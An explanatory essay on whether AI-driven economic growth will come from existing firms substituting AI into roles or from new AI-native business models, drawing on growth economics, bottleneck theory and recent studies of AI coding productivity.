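# Will an AI-driven economic takeoff come through existing firms or through new business models?

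## What is the disagreement about?

An AI-driven economic takeoff is a sharp, sustained rise in economic growth caused by artificial intelligence. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether one will happen, and those who expect it disagree about how. Some think AI systems will take over jobs inside firms that otherwise run much as they do today. Others think firms that adopt AI job by job will gain little, and that fast growth will come from firms, many of them new, whose work can proceed without waiting for people.

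The underlying question is about friction, which here means anything other than the AI's own ability that delays or reduces the output gained from it. Examples include an approval that takes a week, a handoff between two departments, a customer's distrust of a machine's advice, and a law that reserves a decision for a licensed professional. Few people in the dispute deny that such frictions matter today. The disagreement is about which ones will last and what will remove the others.

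### How fast would growth have to be?

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for more than a century. *The Great Inflection*, a debate between Clancy and Besiroglu from the spring of 2023, uses that rate as its baseline. Clancy, an economist, pointed out that electricity, the chemical industry and the computer each transformed the material world, yet their effects are hard to see on a chart of economic growth. Besiroglu, a research scientist, defined "explosive" growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 percent a year, sustained for at least a decade. Other forecasters use a threshold of around 30 percent.

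At the cautious end, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, estimated in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that AI would boost growth by half a percentage point a year, though he called the number very much a guess. His estimate has changed little since. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a summary of a keynote in which he expects growth to rise from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent.

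| Growth per year | Whose figure | Time for the economy to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | The US record | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 percent | Cowen's guess, with AI | 28 years | 1.3 times |
| 20 percent | Besiroglu's bar for "explosive" | Just under 4 years | 6 times |
| 30 percent | The stricter bar | A little over 2.5 years | 14 times |

The gap between the second row and the third is wide. An economy whose growth rose from 2 percent to 6 and stayed there would have had a historic takeoff, but its growth would still be well below anyone's definition of explosive. Cowen's half point hardly counts as a takeoff, although he uses the word in his title.

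Besiroglu thought history gave some support to the idea that growth could reach 20 percent. Growth sped up after the spread of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea all had spells of double-digit growth while they caught up with richer countries. Clancy accepted these precedents but noted that economists do not usually attribute any of them to a sudden influx of intelligence. Catch-up growth also depends on having richer countries to copy. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent, if AI comes to automate the vast majority of the tasks people now do. Both were discussing AI systems far more capable than those of 2023.

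"Takeoff" has a second meaning, which regularly causes confusion. In writing about AI safety, it often means a rise in what AI systems can do, whatever happens to the economy. During an online discussion of Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, one participant realised partway through that they had been using the capability sense while others were talking about GDP. This participant thought capability mattered more for judging how hard it will be to keep advanced AI acting as its makers intend, and wondered whether a separate term for it existed. One kind of takeoff can happen without the other. For example, models might improve very quickly while firms find little use for the improvement. Another reader of the essay came away expecting something like that, with AI leaving the economy mostly unchanged until it is far more capable. From here on, "takeoff" means economic takeoff unless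 otherwise stated.

### An exchange on LessWrong

The dispute over routes appeared in brief in March 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a main subject, when a user asked what existed that would not have existed without AI coding tools. The tools had been available for about two years, and many developers said the tools made them five or ten times as productive, but the user could see no sign of it. Software had not gained five times as many useful features, and a search for projects that had appeared suspiciously fast turned up little besides the reworking of some old code in COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s.

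One possible answer is that programmers did not get much faster. The questioner suspected that they lost the hours they saved when they later had to untangle the code, and guessed that the true gain was 10 to 30 percent. Several working programmers replied with figures in or near that range, and a few claimed to be at least twice as fast. These are the impressions of people who chose to answer, so they are weak evidence. But if programmers are not much faster, friction is not needed to explain why output has not risen.

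One respondent accepted that AI makes programmers faster but argued that the other steps in the process limit the gains. A programmer who works five times as fast adds nothing to output if each task still needs a day from an analyst and a day from a tester. Firms would have to rebuild their processes to benefit, and only some had started.

Critics objected that a start-up has no old process to rebuild. Founders who adopted the tools early could have designed their companies around them from the start, and the AI developers themselves had good reason to reform quickly. The critics asked where to find a start-up that had finished a five-year project in one year, or a young software company that was taking customers from a rival ten times its size.

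The replies did not produce one. One participant argued that a firm cannot speed up *other* organisations by reorganising itself, and that waiting for customers' feedback was often already the main delay in software. Lemonade, an American insurer, did come up as a company doing something of the kind, with the caution that in most markets the software is only part of what the customer buys, so a better product takes time to show. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Lemonade Throws Down the Gauntlet* reports a claim by Schreiber, who speaks for the company, that its founding as an AI-native business (one designed around AI from the start) gives it a ten-year lead over State Farm, Allstate, Progressive and GEICO. The trade publication found the claim cheeky but worth taking seriously. It is still the company's account of itself, and it concerns Lemonade's position against its rivals, while the question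 on LessWrong was about output.

A commenter said the respondent's view was basically Cowen's, in which plentiful intelligence only makes the other constraints matter more. The respondent agreed except on how long the sources of friction will last, which is the whole dispute. Cowen, on this reading, believes they will stay forever. The respondent thought they were temporary and expected a "fairly explosive" takeoff as soon as AI could replace them. The takeoff would come from new business models made for the technology rather than from traditional companies putting AI into individual roles, much as television reached its potential only when producers stopped filming stage plays. In business, using AI well would mean cutting out human delays, human inputs and required human oversight. The respondent called this worrying but did not say why.

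The reply is somewhat unfair to Cowen, who does not say in his post that frictions last forever. He says that the speed of drug approval will limit the supply of new medicines until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "gets its act together", which could one day happen. He also expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which by his account arguably took up to forty years. His forecast requires only that frictions last for decades and matter more as AI improves, so the two positions differ over how long frictions will last.

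### Three claims in one reply

The respondent combines three claims that need different evidence: that the frictions can be removed, that new business models will remove them, and that the result will be explosive. Someone could accept any one of these and doubt the others.

A firm can remove these frictions without a new business model. If AI models become good enough to do the work of the analyst, the programmer and the tester, the delays between them will shrink as readily in an eighty-year-old company with its old organisation chart as in a new one. The respondent's wording leaves this possibility open, because AI can *replace* a source of friction, such as by doing the testing, without the firm cutting out that step so that no human or machine does it.

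The claim about means can also be true when most frictions remain. A new insurer might avoid the internal delays of its older competitors and win their customers, while the same regulators took just as long to approve its products. New business models would then be the best way to remove the frictions that can be removed, but the economy as a whole might barely change.

Examples of fast companies are not enough to establish whether growth will become explosive, because one industry could eliminate all its delays and still be too small to change national growth by more than a fraction of a percentage point. But Besiroglu argued that output could rise ten- or a hundredfold even if a quarter of all tasks remained permanently beyond AI. If he is right, explosive growth could arrive while many human bottlenecks remain. Clancy did not accept this, and the two disagree about how easily abundant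 machine work can make up for scarce human work.

### Two routes

AI might raise output in two ways. On the *substitution route*, AI takes over tasks or roles while the firm's processes stay as they are. On the *reorganisation route*, new or rebuilt firms design their processes and products around AI.

The LessWrong example of a software team shows the contrast. Under substitution, an AI system does the programmer's job, and perhaps later the tester's, but the work still passes from specification to code to test, with the same documents at each handoff. Under reorganisation, someone asks why those stages exist. A company might let an AI system write, test and release small changes all day and learn from what customers do with them. It might also sell something that would have made no sense when each change took three people three days.

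Besiroglu gave a reason to take substitution seriously. Earlier technologies each automated a small part of production and required expensive, coordinated changes to the rest. An AI system that can do whatever a person can might take on many tasks at once with far fewer changes to existing processes, because those processes are already designed around human workers. The argument depends on the AI being that capable. If it can do only 70% of a job, someone has to work out who does the rest, which means starting to redesign the process.

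The routes differ in whether a firm keeps the old work process or designs a new one, not in the firm's age. An incumbent, meaning a firm established before current AI, can replace its procedures, and a start-up can copy the departments and sign-offs of its founders' former employers. A firm can also take both routes at once, adding AI to its accounts department while another team rebuilds customer service from scratch. One route can turn into the other, because once AI does all three jobs in the software team, no one needs the handoff documents, and sooner or later a manager will abolish them.

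This makes the routes hard to tell apart in national statistics. The Asset's *Cracking AI productivity paradox* compares two American trends. On Gallup's figures, the share of adults using AI at work at least a few times a year rose from under a quarter in early 2023 to almost half by 2026. Productivity growth, meanwhile, picked up briefly in 2024 but had fallen back towards its old rate by mid-2025. The article attributes this gap to differences in firms' capacity to turn faster tasks into a faster system, which is what a believer in reorganisation would expect. But Gallup's share includes people who use AI only a few times a year, and such light use would not raise productivity under either theory.

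### How long will a friction last?

Much depends on which frictions persist, so a three-question test that sorts them by what would end them is useful.

1. **Does the friction end when models improve?** A senior programmer who rereads every line because the AI system makes mistakes will have less reason to do so as the mistakes become rare.
2. **Does it end when a new firm designs around it?** Better models do nothing about a committee that meets once a month. Cowen offers the Faculty Senate, the assembly in which American professors debate university business, as his cure for optimism about adoption. A new institution could simply be founded without one, if students and funders would accept it.
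3. **Does it end only when a legislature, a regulator or the public changes its mind?** Approval of medicines by the FDA belongs here. A start-up has to wait for it just as an old pharmaceutical company does.

A *durable friction* is one that remains even after models improve and new firms enter the market. Ending it takes a political or social decision, and if the limit is physical, it may never end. For example, a political decision can't shorten the time a slow disease takes to show whether a drug has worked.

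Some obstacles fall under more than one question. In remarks to *The Economist*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), Cowen named energy, human stupidity, regulation, shortage of data and institutional sluggishness as things that could hold AI back. Competitors can get around sluggishness inside a company, but regulation is plainly durable. Energy is a mixed case, since a power station takes years to build and permission to build it is a political decision. Human stupidity is also mixed, because a rival firm can do without another company's bad managers but cannot replace voters.

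Even durable restrictions could eventually be lifted. A commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, LessWrong's posting of the same essay, credits a writer named Repetto with predicting that AI-designed cures for obesity and similar conditions would, within five years, create enough popular demand to force rapid change on the FDA. In the discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI* mentioned earlier, one participant expected competition between countries to force change. If AI could double GDP in four years, some governments would let it, and the rest would follow when they saw themselves falling behind. Four years is roughly the doubling time at Besiroglu's 20 percent growth, so this argument assumes that at least one country has already lifted its restrictions and had its takeoff. It therefore explains how a takeoff would spread better than how one would start. A reviewer of *Heretical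 Thoughts on AI* concluded instead that better technology is not enough by itself to remove bottlenecks created by bad policy, and that anyone who thinks bad policy is common should expect less from AI in the near term.

Human oversight, the last item on the LessWrong respondent's list of things to cut, is the hardest to classify. An employee may sign off an AI system's work because the system still makes errors, because the company has always had a sign-off at that stage, or because the law requires a responsible person. The sign-off looks the same in each case, but how long it will keep slowing production depends on the reason for it.

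## Why can faster workers leave a firm's output unchanged?

Suppose the analyst, programmer and tester in the LessWrong respondent's example each spend one day on every item of work, in that order. Each item takes three days, but the three people work on different items at the same time, so the firm finishes one item a day.

Now an AI tool makes the programmer five times as fast. Each item takes 2.2 days instead of 3. The firm still finishes one item a day, because the analyst prepares only one and the tester can test only one. Customers get each item sooner, which may be worth something, but the programmer has nothing to do for four-fifths of the day.

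The problem gets worse if she keeps busy by writing her own specifications and hands over five items a day. The tester clears one a day, so the pile grows by four a day, and after twenty working days eighty items are waiting. The newest will reach a customer about four months later. The firm's programming figures are the best it has ever had, but its output is the same as before.

Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who turned to writing about management in the 1980s, built his *theory of constraints* on this point. The bottleneck is the step that limits the output of the whole process, and speeding up any other step does not raise output. A blog post, *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, applies the theory to AI coding and argues that typing was never the bottleneck. If programming had been the firm's bottleneck, taking three days while the other steps took one day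 each, the same tool would have tripled output from one item every three days to one a day. The analyst's and tester's steps would then have been the bottlenecks.

The firm in the example could also rearrange its staff. With the tool, an item needs only 2.2 days of labour in total, so three people who could do one another's jobs would finish 1.36 items a day. This 36 percent gain is available as soon as the tool arrives, but the firm has to change who does what to get it.

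### How large can the gain get?

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, described the general limit in 1967, when engineers wanted to know how much faster a computer would run if they sped up only part of a calculation. If *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *k* is how many times faster it gets, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

The denominator is the time the job now takes, as a share of the old time. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part shrinks to p/k. In the three-worker firm, p is one third and k is 5, which gives the same 1.36. So the formula describes one person doing every step, or a team that can share the work freely. A team with fixed roles can gain less, as the example showed.

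| Share of work accelerated | Speed-up if AI is 5 times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 50 percent | 1.67 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 3.6 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 4.8 | 100 |

Programmers who spend 30 percent of their time writing code therefore gain about 32 percent from a tool that makes coding five times faster, and at most 43 percent from faster coding alone. Once a tool is fairly fast, widening the share of work it covers helps much more than speeding up the same task further. This gives some support to the substitution route, since a model that learns to do the tester's job as well raises that share without anyone redrawing the process.

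The formula holds only if the rest of the work takes as long as before, but AI can add to it. If checking the AI's code takes a tenth of the original total time, the 32 percent gain falls to 16 percent.

### Are the programmers faster?

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether AI makes programmers faster, which the example assumes. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three trials in which companies gave randomly chosen developers an early tool that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26 percent more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 points. But in a trial that the research organisation METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer over their tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). They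 also believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, which is a reason to be careful with the self-reports on LessWrong.

The METR trial tested the tools of early 2025, and METR (2026) thinks developers are probably faster with AI now than they were then. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, again choosing at random which tasks they could use AI on. This time, the ten developers who had been in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI and the 47 newcomers took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

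METR does not trust these numbers. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason, and one admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty by hand. The tasks held back were the ones on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off other developers, and those who ran several AI agents at once could not say how long any one task had taken. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, but no one can determine the size of the bias from the data.

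### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed record of what happens after programmers speed up comes from a mid-sized software company that sells to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it makes it part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

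The company reached that level in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI did not cause all of this increase. The main estimate, which compares each developer's output before and after adoption and allows for other changes at the company each month, is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Stricter methods gave smaller estimates, and one was consistent with no effect. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

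The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not hit the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Like the tester, the reviewers then had more work to check. The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice the load. For the slowest tenth of pull requests, the time from first commit (a saved change to the code) to merging or closing rose through 2025 and peaked at around 66 hours or more. Pull requests written with AI also took about 20 percent longer than others to go from the first human review to a decision, even when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

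The delays fell in 2026 because the company let more changes skip human review, not because people reviewed faster. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Among pull requests that did get a human comment, the slowest tenth took around 73 hours or more, up from 63 before the rush.

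If the company had kept requiring written human comments on the same share of changes, and each reviewer had kept commenting at the same rate, the volume of changes could have grown only as fast as the number of reviewers. By a rough calculation, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 3.1. The company avoided this bottleneck by changing its review process. It was an established firm with a codebase begun in 2012, which counts against the idea that only new firms can make such changes. However, AI adoption raised developers' output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones.

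It is unclear whether the company now produces twice as much of anything its customers want. The share of code changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring about quality, but He and colleagues had no data on outages, long-term maintenance or the value of the added code. They also regard the company as close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Spending on its main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

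### How much of the extra code reaches users?

A merged change must still go through later stages before it becomes part of a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared the two over the following months. As a check, they ran the same comparison for a paid GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting effect.

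The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, the kind used in the three company trials; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that do a task on their own. The increases below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents alongside | Agents alone | All three, as a multiple of the old level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 |
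| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none possible | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases, the packaged versions that go out to users, rose by 30 percent. The increase in releases also varied by coding agent. Developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code published 29 percent more releases, while the estimated increases for GitHub's and OpenAI's agents are close to zero.

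Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with fresh effort of its own. Much depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Below one, every input is essential. The autocomplete results fit best with an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the arriving work. If the arriving work then grows by a factor A, the stage's own output grows by a factor of

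(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. After the five later stages, that increase yields about 9 percent more releases, close to the 10 percent in the data. Unlimited code at the first stage would also yield about 9 percent, because even an infinite A can raise the next stage's output by only 59 percent. This is a stricter version of Amdahl's ceiling, and growth economists use the same reasoning about weak links in whole economies.

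Two parameters fitted to five data points cannot establish how software production works, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. Agents working alongside developers also raised files, commits and pull requests by far more than the formula predicts from their extra code, which is consistent with a rising p. The agents presumably help with those stages directly.

Counting releases can understate a firm's output. A team that publishes monthly produces twelve releases a year no matter how much it puts into each one, so some of the missing output may be in larger releases.

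App store counts show whether more software is reaching users, and they partly answer the LessWrong question of March 2025 about where all the new software was. Apple's App Store took in between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Google's Play Store recovered modestly after years of decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

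But people did not use more new software. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores for which they had usage data. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Either the additional apps are poor, or good ones go unnoticed when so many arrive at once, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. If good apps are going unnoticed, the bottleneck is customers' attention, which no software firm can increase by reorganising its staff.

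In Eastwood's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer blames workflows that predate AI and recommends smaller teams, with more people at the end of the process. That advice would help with testing and release, but it would do little to help people find an app.

### What do executives report?

AI has spread furthest in the software industry, so its effects across the whole economy should be smaller, and they are very small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, yet 89 percent of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years. The average gain across all firms was 0.29 percent.

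Bottlenecks may be part of the reason, but light use could explain much of it. Executives in the survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and American employees reported about 1.8. If AI saves a fifth of the time on the tasks people use it for, 1.8 hours a week adds roughly 1 percent to what someone gets done in a 40-hour week. An executive could easily miss a gain that small, or tick "no impact". The average gain in the survey is also approximate, because executives chose between broad bands, and the researchers counted any gain below 5 percent as 2.5 percent and anything larger as 7.5 percent.

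Adoption is even harder to measure. In a US Census Bureau survey, 18 percent of American businesses were using AI in December 2025, with 21 percent expected within six months. Yotzov and colleagues found 78 percent among American firms at about the same time, and they cite a 2025 figure of 88 percent from the consulting firm McKinsey. The surveys have different respondents and define use differently. As with Gallup's figures, very light use can count, so high adoption with flat productivity does not show that anything is blocking the gains.

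National statistics cannot settle the question either, because a gain of 0.29 percent over three years is about a tenth of a percentage point a year, and US productivity growth regularly changes by more than that for unrelated reasons. The pickup in 2024 and the slowdown by mid-2025 that The Asset described would look much the same with or without such a gain.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or 2.3 percent in the United States. The 1.4 percent works out to almost exactly Cowen's half a point a year. The executives have a good record of forecasting their own sales and staffing a year ahead, but they have never had to forecast a technology like this one. The survey also covers only existing firms, so it would miss most of the growth if that growth comes mainly from companies that do not exist yet.

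### Is a bottleneck the right explanation?

Flat output has at least four possible causes, and they leave different traces.

| Possible cause | What it would look like | Who has data that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak models | Workers are no faster at their own tasks | Cui and colleagues; METR |
| A bottleneck | Work piles up after the faster step | He and colleagues; Demirer and colleagues in part |
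| Poor measurement | Output improves in ways the chosen count misses | None of them fully |
| A lag | The gain grows with time since adoption | He and colleagues; Demirer and colleagues |

Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether AI speeds up a worker, but they don't show whether the firm produces more as a result. A survey of executives can cover the whole firm, but it can't distinguish between the four causes because any of them would lead executives to answer "no impact".

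Lag is the hardest explanation to separate from the others. At the software company, the estimated effect was to multiply a developer's pull requests by 1.51 after three months of use, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine. According to He and colleagues, most of this growth came from accumulated use, which would mean that firms need time more than better models. Demirer and colleagues lean towards better models as the explanation. Among developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain levelled off, then jumped when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. Developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model did not change for months, showed no such growth.

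Neither side has a clean test. The autocomplete comparison may understate learning, because there is far more to learn about directing an agent than about accepting a suggested line of code. When He and colleagues tested a fake model release in a month without a real one, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases. Better models and heavier use arrived together at that company, so the data cannot separate their effects.

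The bottleneck explanation has better support, at least for code review, because He and colleagues observed both the review queue and a fall in overall delays once the company let some changes bypass it. Weak models or bad measurement would not produce both. The evidence comes from one company, which did not choose at random which changes could bypass the queue, but no survey of adoption or profits comes as close to identifying the step that held up the work.

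## How much can growth accelerate while some tasks still need people?

The software company shortened its review queue by changing its own rules. Those changes could not have sped up a slow regulator, ended a shortage of electricians, or given customers time to try another app. Cowen's forecast of slow growth depends on obstacles like these, which limit output across whole industries. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth economists at Stanford, have built a mathematical model of the same idea that can be used to calculate how much growth is possible when a given set of tasks still needs people.

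### Cowen's argument

Cowen starts with *cost disease*, an idea associated with the economists William Baumol and William Bowen. Industries whose productivity grows slowly tend to take up a larger share of the economy over time. Suppose half of all workers make software, half care for the elderly, and people always want the two in the same proportions. If AI makes the software workers ten times as productive, most of them can move into care. The economy can then produce 82 percent more of both, with 91 percent of workers in care. Another tenfold improvement in software raises output by only another 9 percent, because few software workers are left to move.

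Cowen thinks much of the American economy already resembles the care half of this example. Governments run or subsidise many of the slow industries, and he expects these industries to adopt AI late or use it badly. As AI makes the rest of the economy more efficient, they will count for more in measured growth.

He applies similar reasoning within industries, using drug approval as his example. Slow adopters and employees who hate AI can also limit what AI adds.

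He then goes further with the *O-ring model*, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The most fragile or hardest-to-replace part limits the whole process, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains. If a product needs ten steps and each works 95 percent of the time, about 60 percent of attempts succeed. Perfecting nine of the steps raises the figure to 95 percent, and only improving the tenth can raise it further.

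Cowen compares this to a basketball team whose opponents keep attacking its worst defender. He expects people to become the worst performers in teams that include AI, which would waste much of each new model's extra intelligence. He also notes that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to him that adding intelligence to a workplace does not raise its output dramatically.

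But Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations in which the machine does not have to work with people. The LessWrong respondent expected takeoff to come from firms designed so that machines rarely have to work with people. If such firms could produce much of what people buy, the O-ring argument would mostly not apply to them, though cost disease would still apply to everything they could not produce.

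Cowen also argues from history that new technologies usually spread more slowly than well-informed observers expect. He admits that he cannot explain why American growth has stayed so close to 2 percent, and he thinks the puzzle should make people wary of any forecast far from that rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that growth may have held steady because the great inventions kept it from slowing. If so, AI might only keep it at 2 percent for a while longer.

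Cowen also argued in February 2025 that market prices did not imply a rapid transformation, even though traders knew about AI. This evidence depends on the traders' judgement and needs rechecking as prices change. Cowen is optimistic about the technology but doubts that standard growth models can predict how long people will take to fit it in with everything else they do.

None of these arguments leads to a number, and Cowen's half a percentage point remains a guess. If annual growth were 2.5 percent instead of 2 percent for thirty years, the economy would end up about 16 percent larger.

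### What makes a task essential?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, replace the guess with a model. They treat production as a large number of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks then combine into total output:

Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

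Here Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task done, the α's are their weights, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so a task's term shrinks as more of the task gets done, and the terms for scarce tasks dominate the sum.

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and one unit each of two equally weighted tasks produces an output of 1. Increasing the first task to ten units raises output to 1.82, and increasing it to a million raises output to just under 2. If the second task stopped, output would fall to zero, so it is a weak link, meaning a task that production cannot do without. With an elasticity above one, output would grow without limit as the first task became more abundant.

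Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Most studies measure how easily capital can replace labour, which includes replacing people with machines *within* a task, so Jones and Tonetti treat those estimates as an upper limit on σ. They cite a meta-analysis with an average of 0.3 and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7.

They also consider computing power, which has become vastly cheaper. If it could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so much of it that its share of income rose. The share did rise in the late 1990s, from 3.7 to 4.3 percent, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This supports an elasticity of substitution below one for the work computers have done so far, but it is weaker evidence about AI systems that can take over many more kinds of work.

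Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2025, reached a very different estimate by looking at the pandemic, when about a third of the American workforce moved online. He took remote work as a rough guide to what AI could automate. His optimistic case used an elasticity of 10 between remote and other work, so a thousandfold increase in remote work would multiply output about 300 times. At his pessimistic value of 0.5, the same increase would multiply output by only 1.5 to 3, depending on how many people moved into other jobs.

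The pandemic is a poor test of the optimistic value because firms moved the work that was easiest to do from home, and government spending supported output. Even a correct estimate might not hold for such a large change. If online entertainment becomes very cheap, people may watch more of it instead of going to restaurants, which looks like easy substitution. But the entertainment still needs electricity and screens, and once these make up nearly all its cost, cheaper scripts hardly reduce the price. In one critic's simplified model, the measured elasticity starts above 10, but output never exceeds about 2.3 times its original level.

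### What if most of the economy became free?

Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. In a competitive economy, a group of tasks with a share *s* of spending also makes up a share *s* of the sum in the production function. If those tasks become unlimited, their terms fall to zero and only 1 − s of the sum remains. Output therefore grows by a factor of

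(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of spending that becomes free | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, making a share s of the economy free multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so making it free would raise output by about 2 percent. Making 90 percent of the economy free would raise output tenfold.

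The tenfold rise adds about 2.3 percent a year if it takes a century, about 8 percent a year if it takes thirty years, and 26 percent a year if it takes ten. The last rate is above Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth. An economy can therefore have a takeoff while a tenth of it still depends entirely on people, provided machines take over the other nine-tenths quickly.

Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. With their elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises output by a little less than a fifth. Conversable Economist reports a gain of 19 percent from Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, but in that example AI replaces half of all inputs. With an elasticity of 0.2, the formula also gives 19 percent for that example.

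These calculations assume that the accountants and programmers whose work has become free do not take other jobs. If they moved into the remaining human jobs, and did them as well as the people already there, the same production function would give a gain of about 48 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. This is the same difference as between the fixed and flexible teams in the three-worker firm, but for a whole country. Many accountants would make poor electricians, at least for a few years, so the true gain is probably between the figure without job changes and 48 percent.

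The movement of workers also matters to Besiroglu's claim that output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks. Suppose those tasks account for a quarter of spending and everything else becomes free. If no one changes jobs, a tenfold rise requires an elasticity of about 0.62. But labour earns about two-thirds of national income, so if all other workers moved into those tasks, the tasks would have about 2.7 times as much labour as before. An elasticity of 0.5 would then be enough for a tenfold rise, and even 0.3 would give almost a fivefold rise. A hundredfold rise would still require more than 0.7, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence Jones and Tonetti cite.

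### How quickly does growth rise in the simulations?

To turn the static calculation into a forecast, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines take over tasks, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Combining these figures with official productivity data, they estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap is at least 9.5 points.

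Their simulations add a feedback loop in which research produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, which pays for more research. AI can speed up this loop by automating research tasks too. But the simulations also assume that people improve at their own tasks by only half a percent a year.

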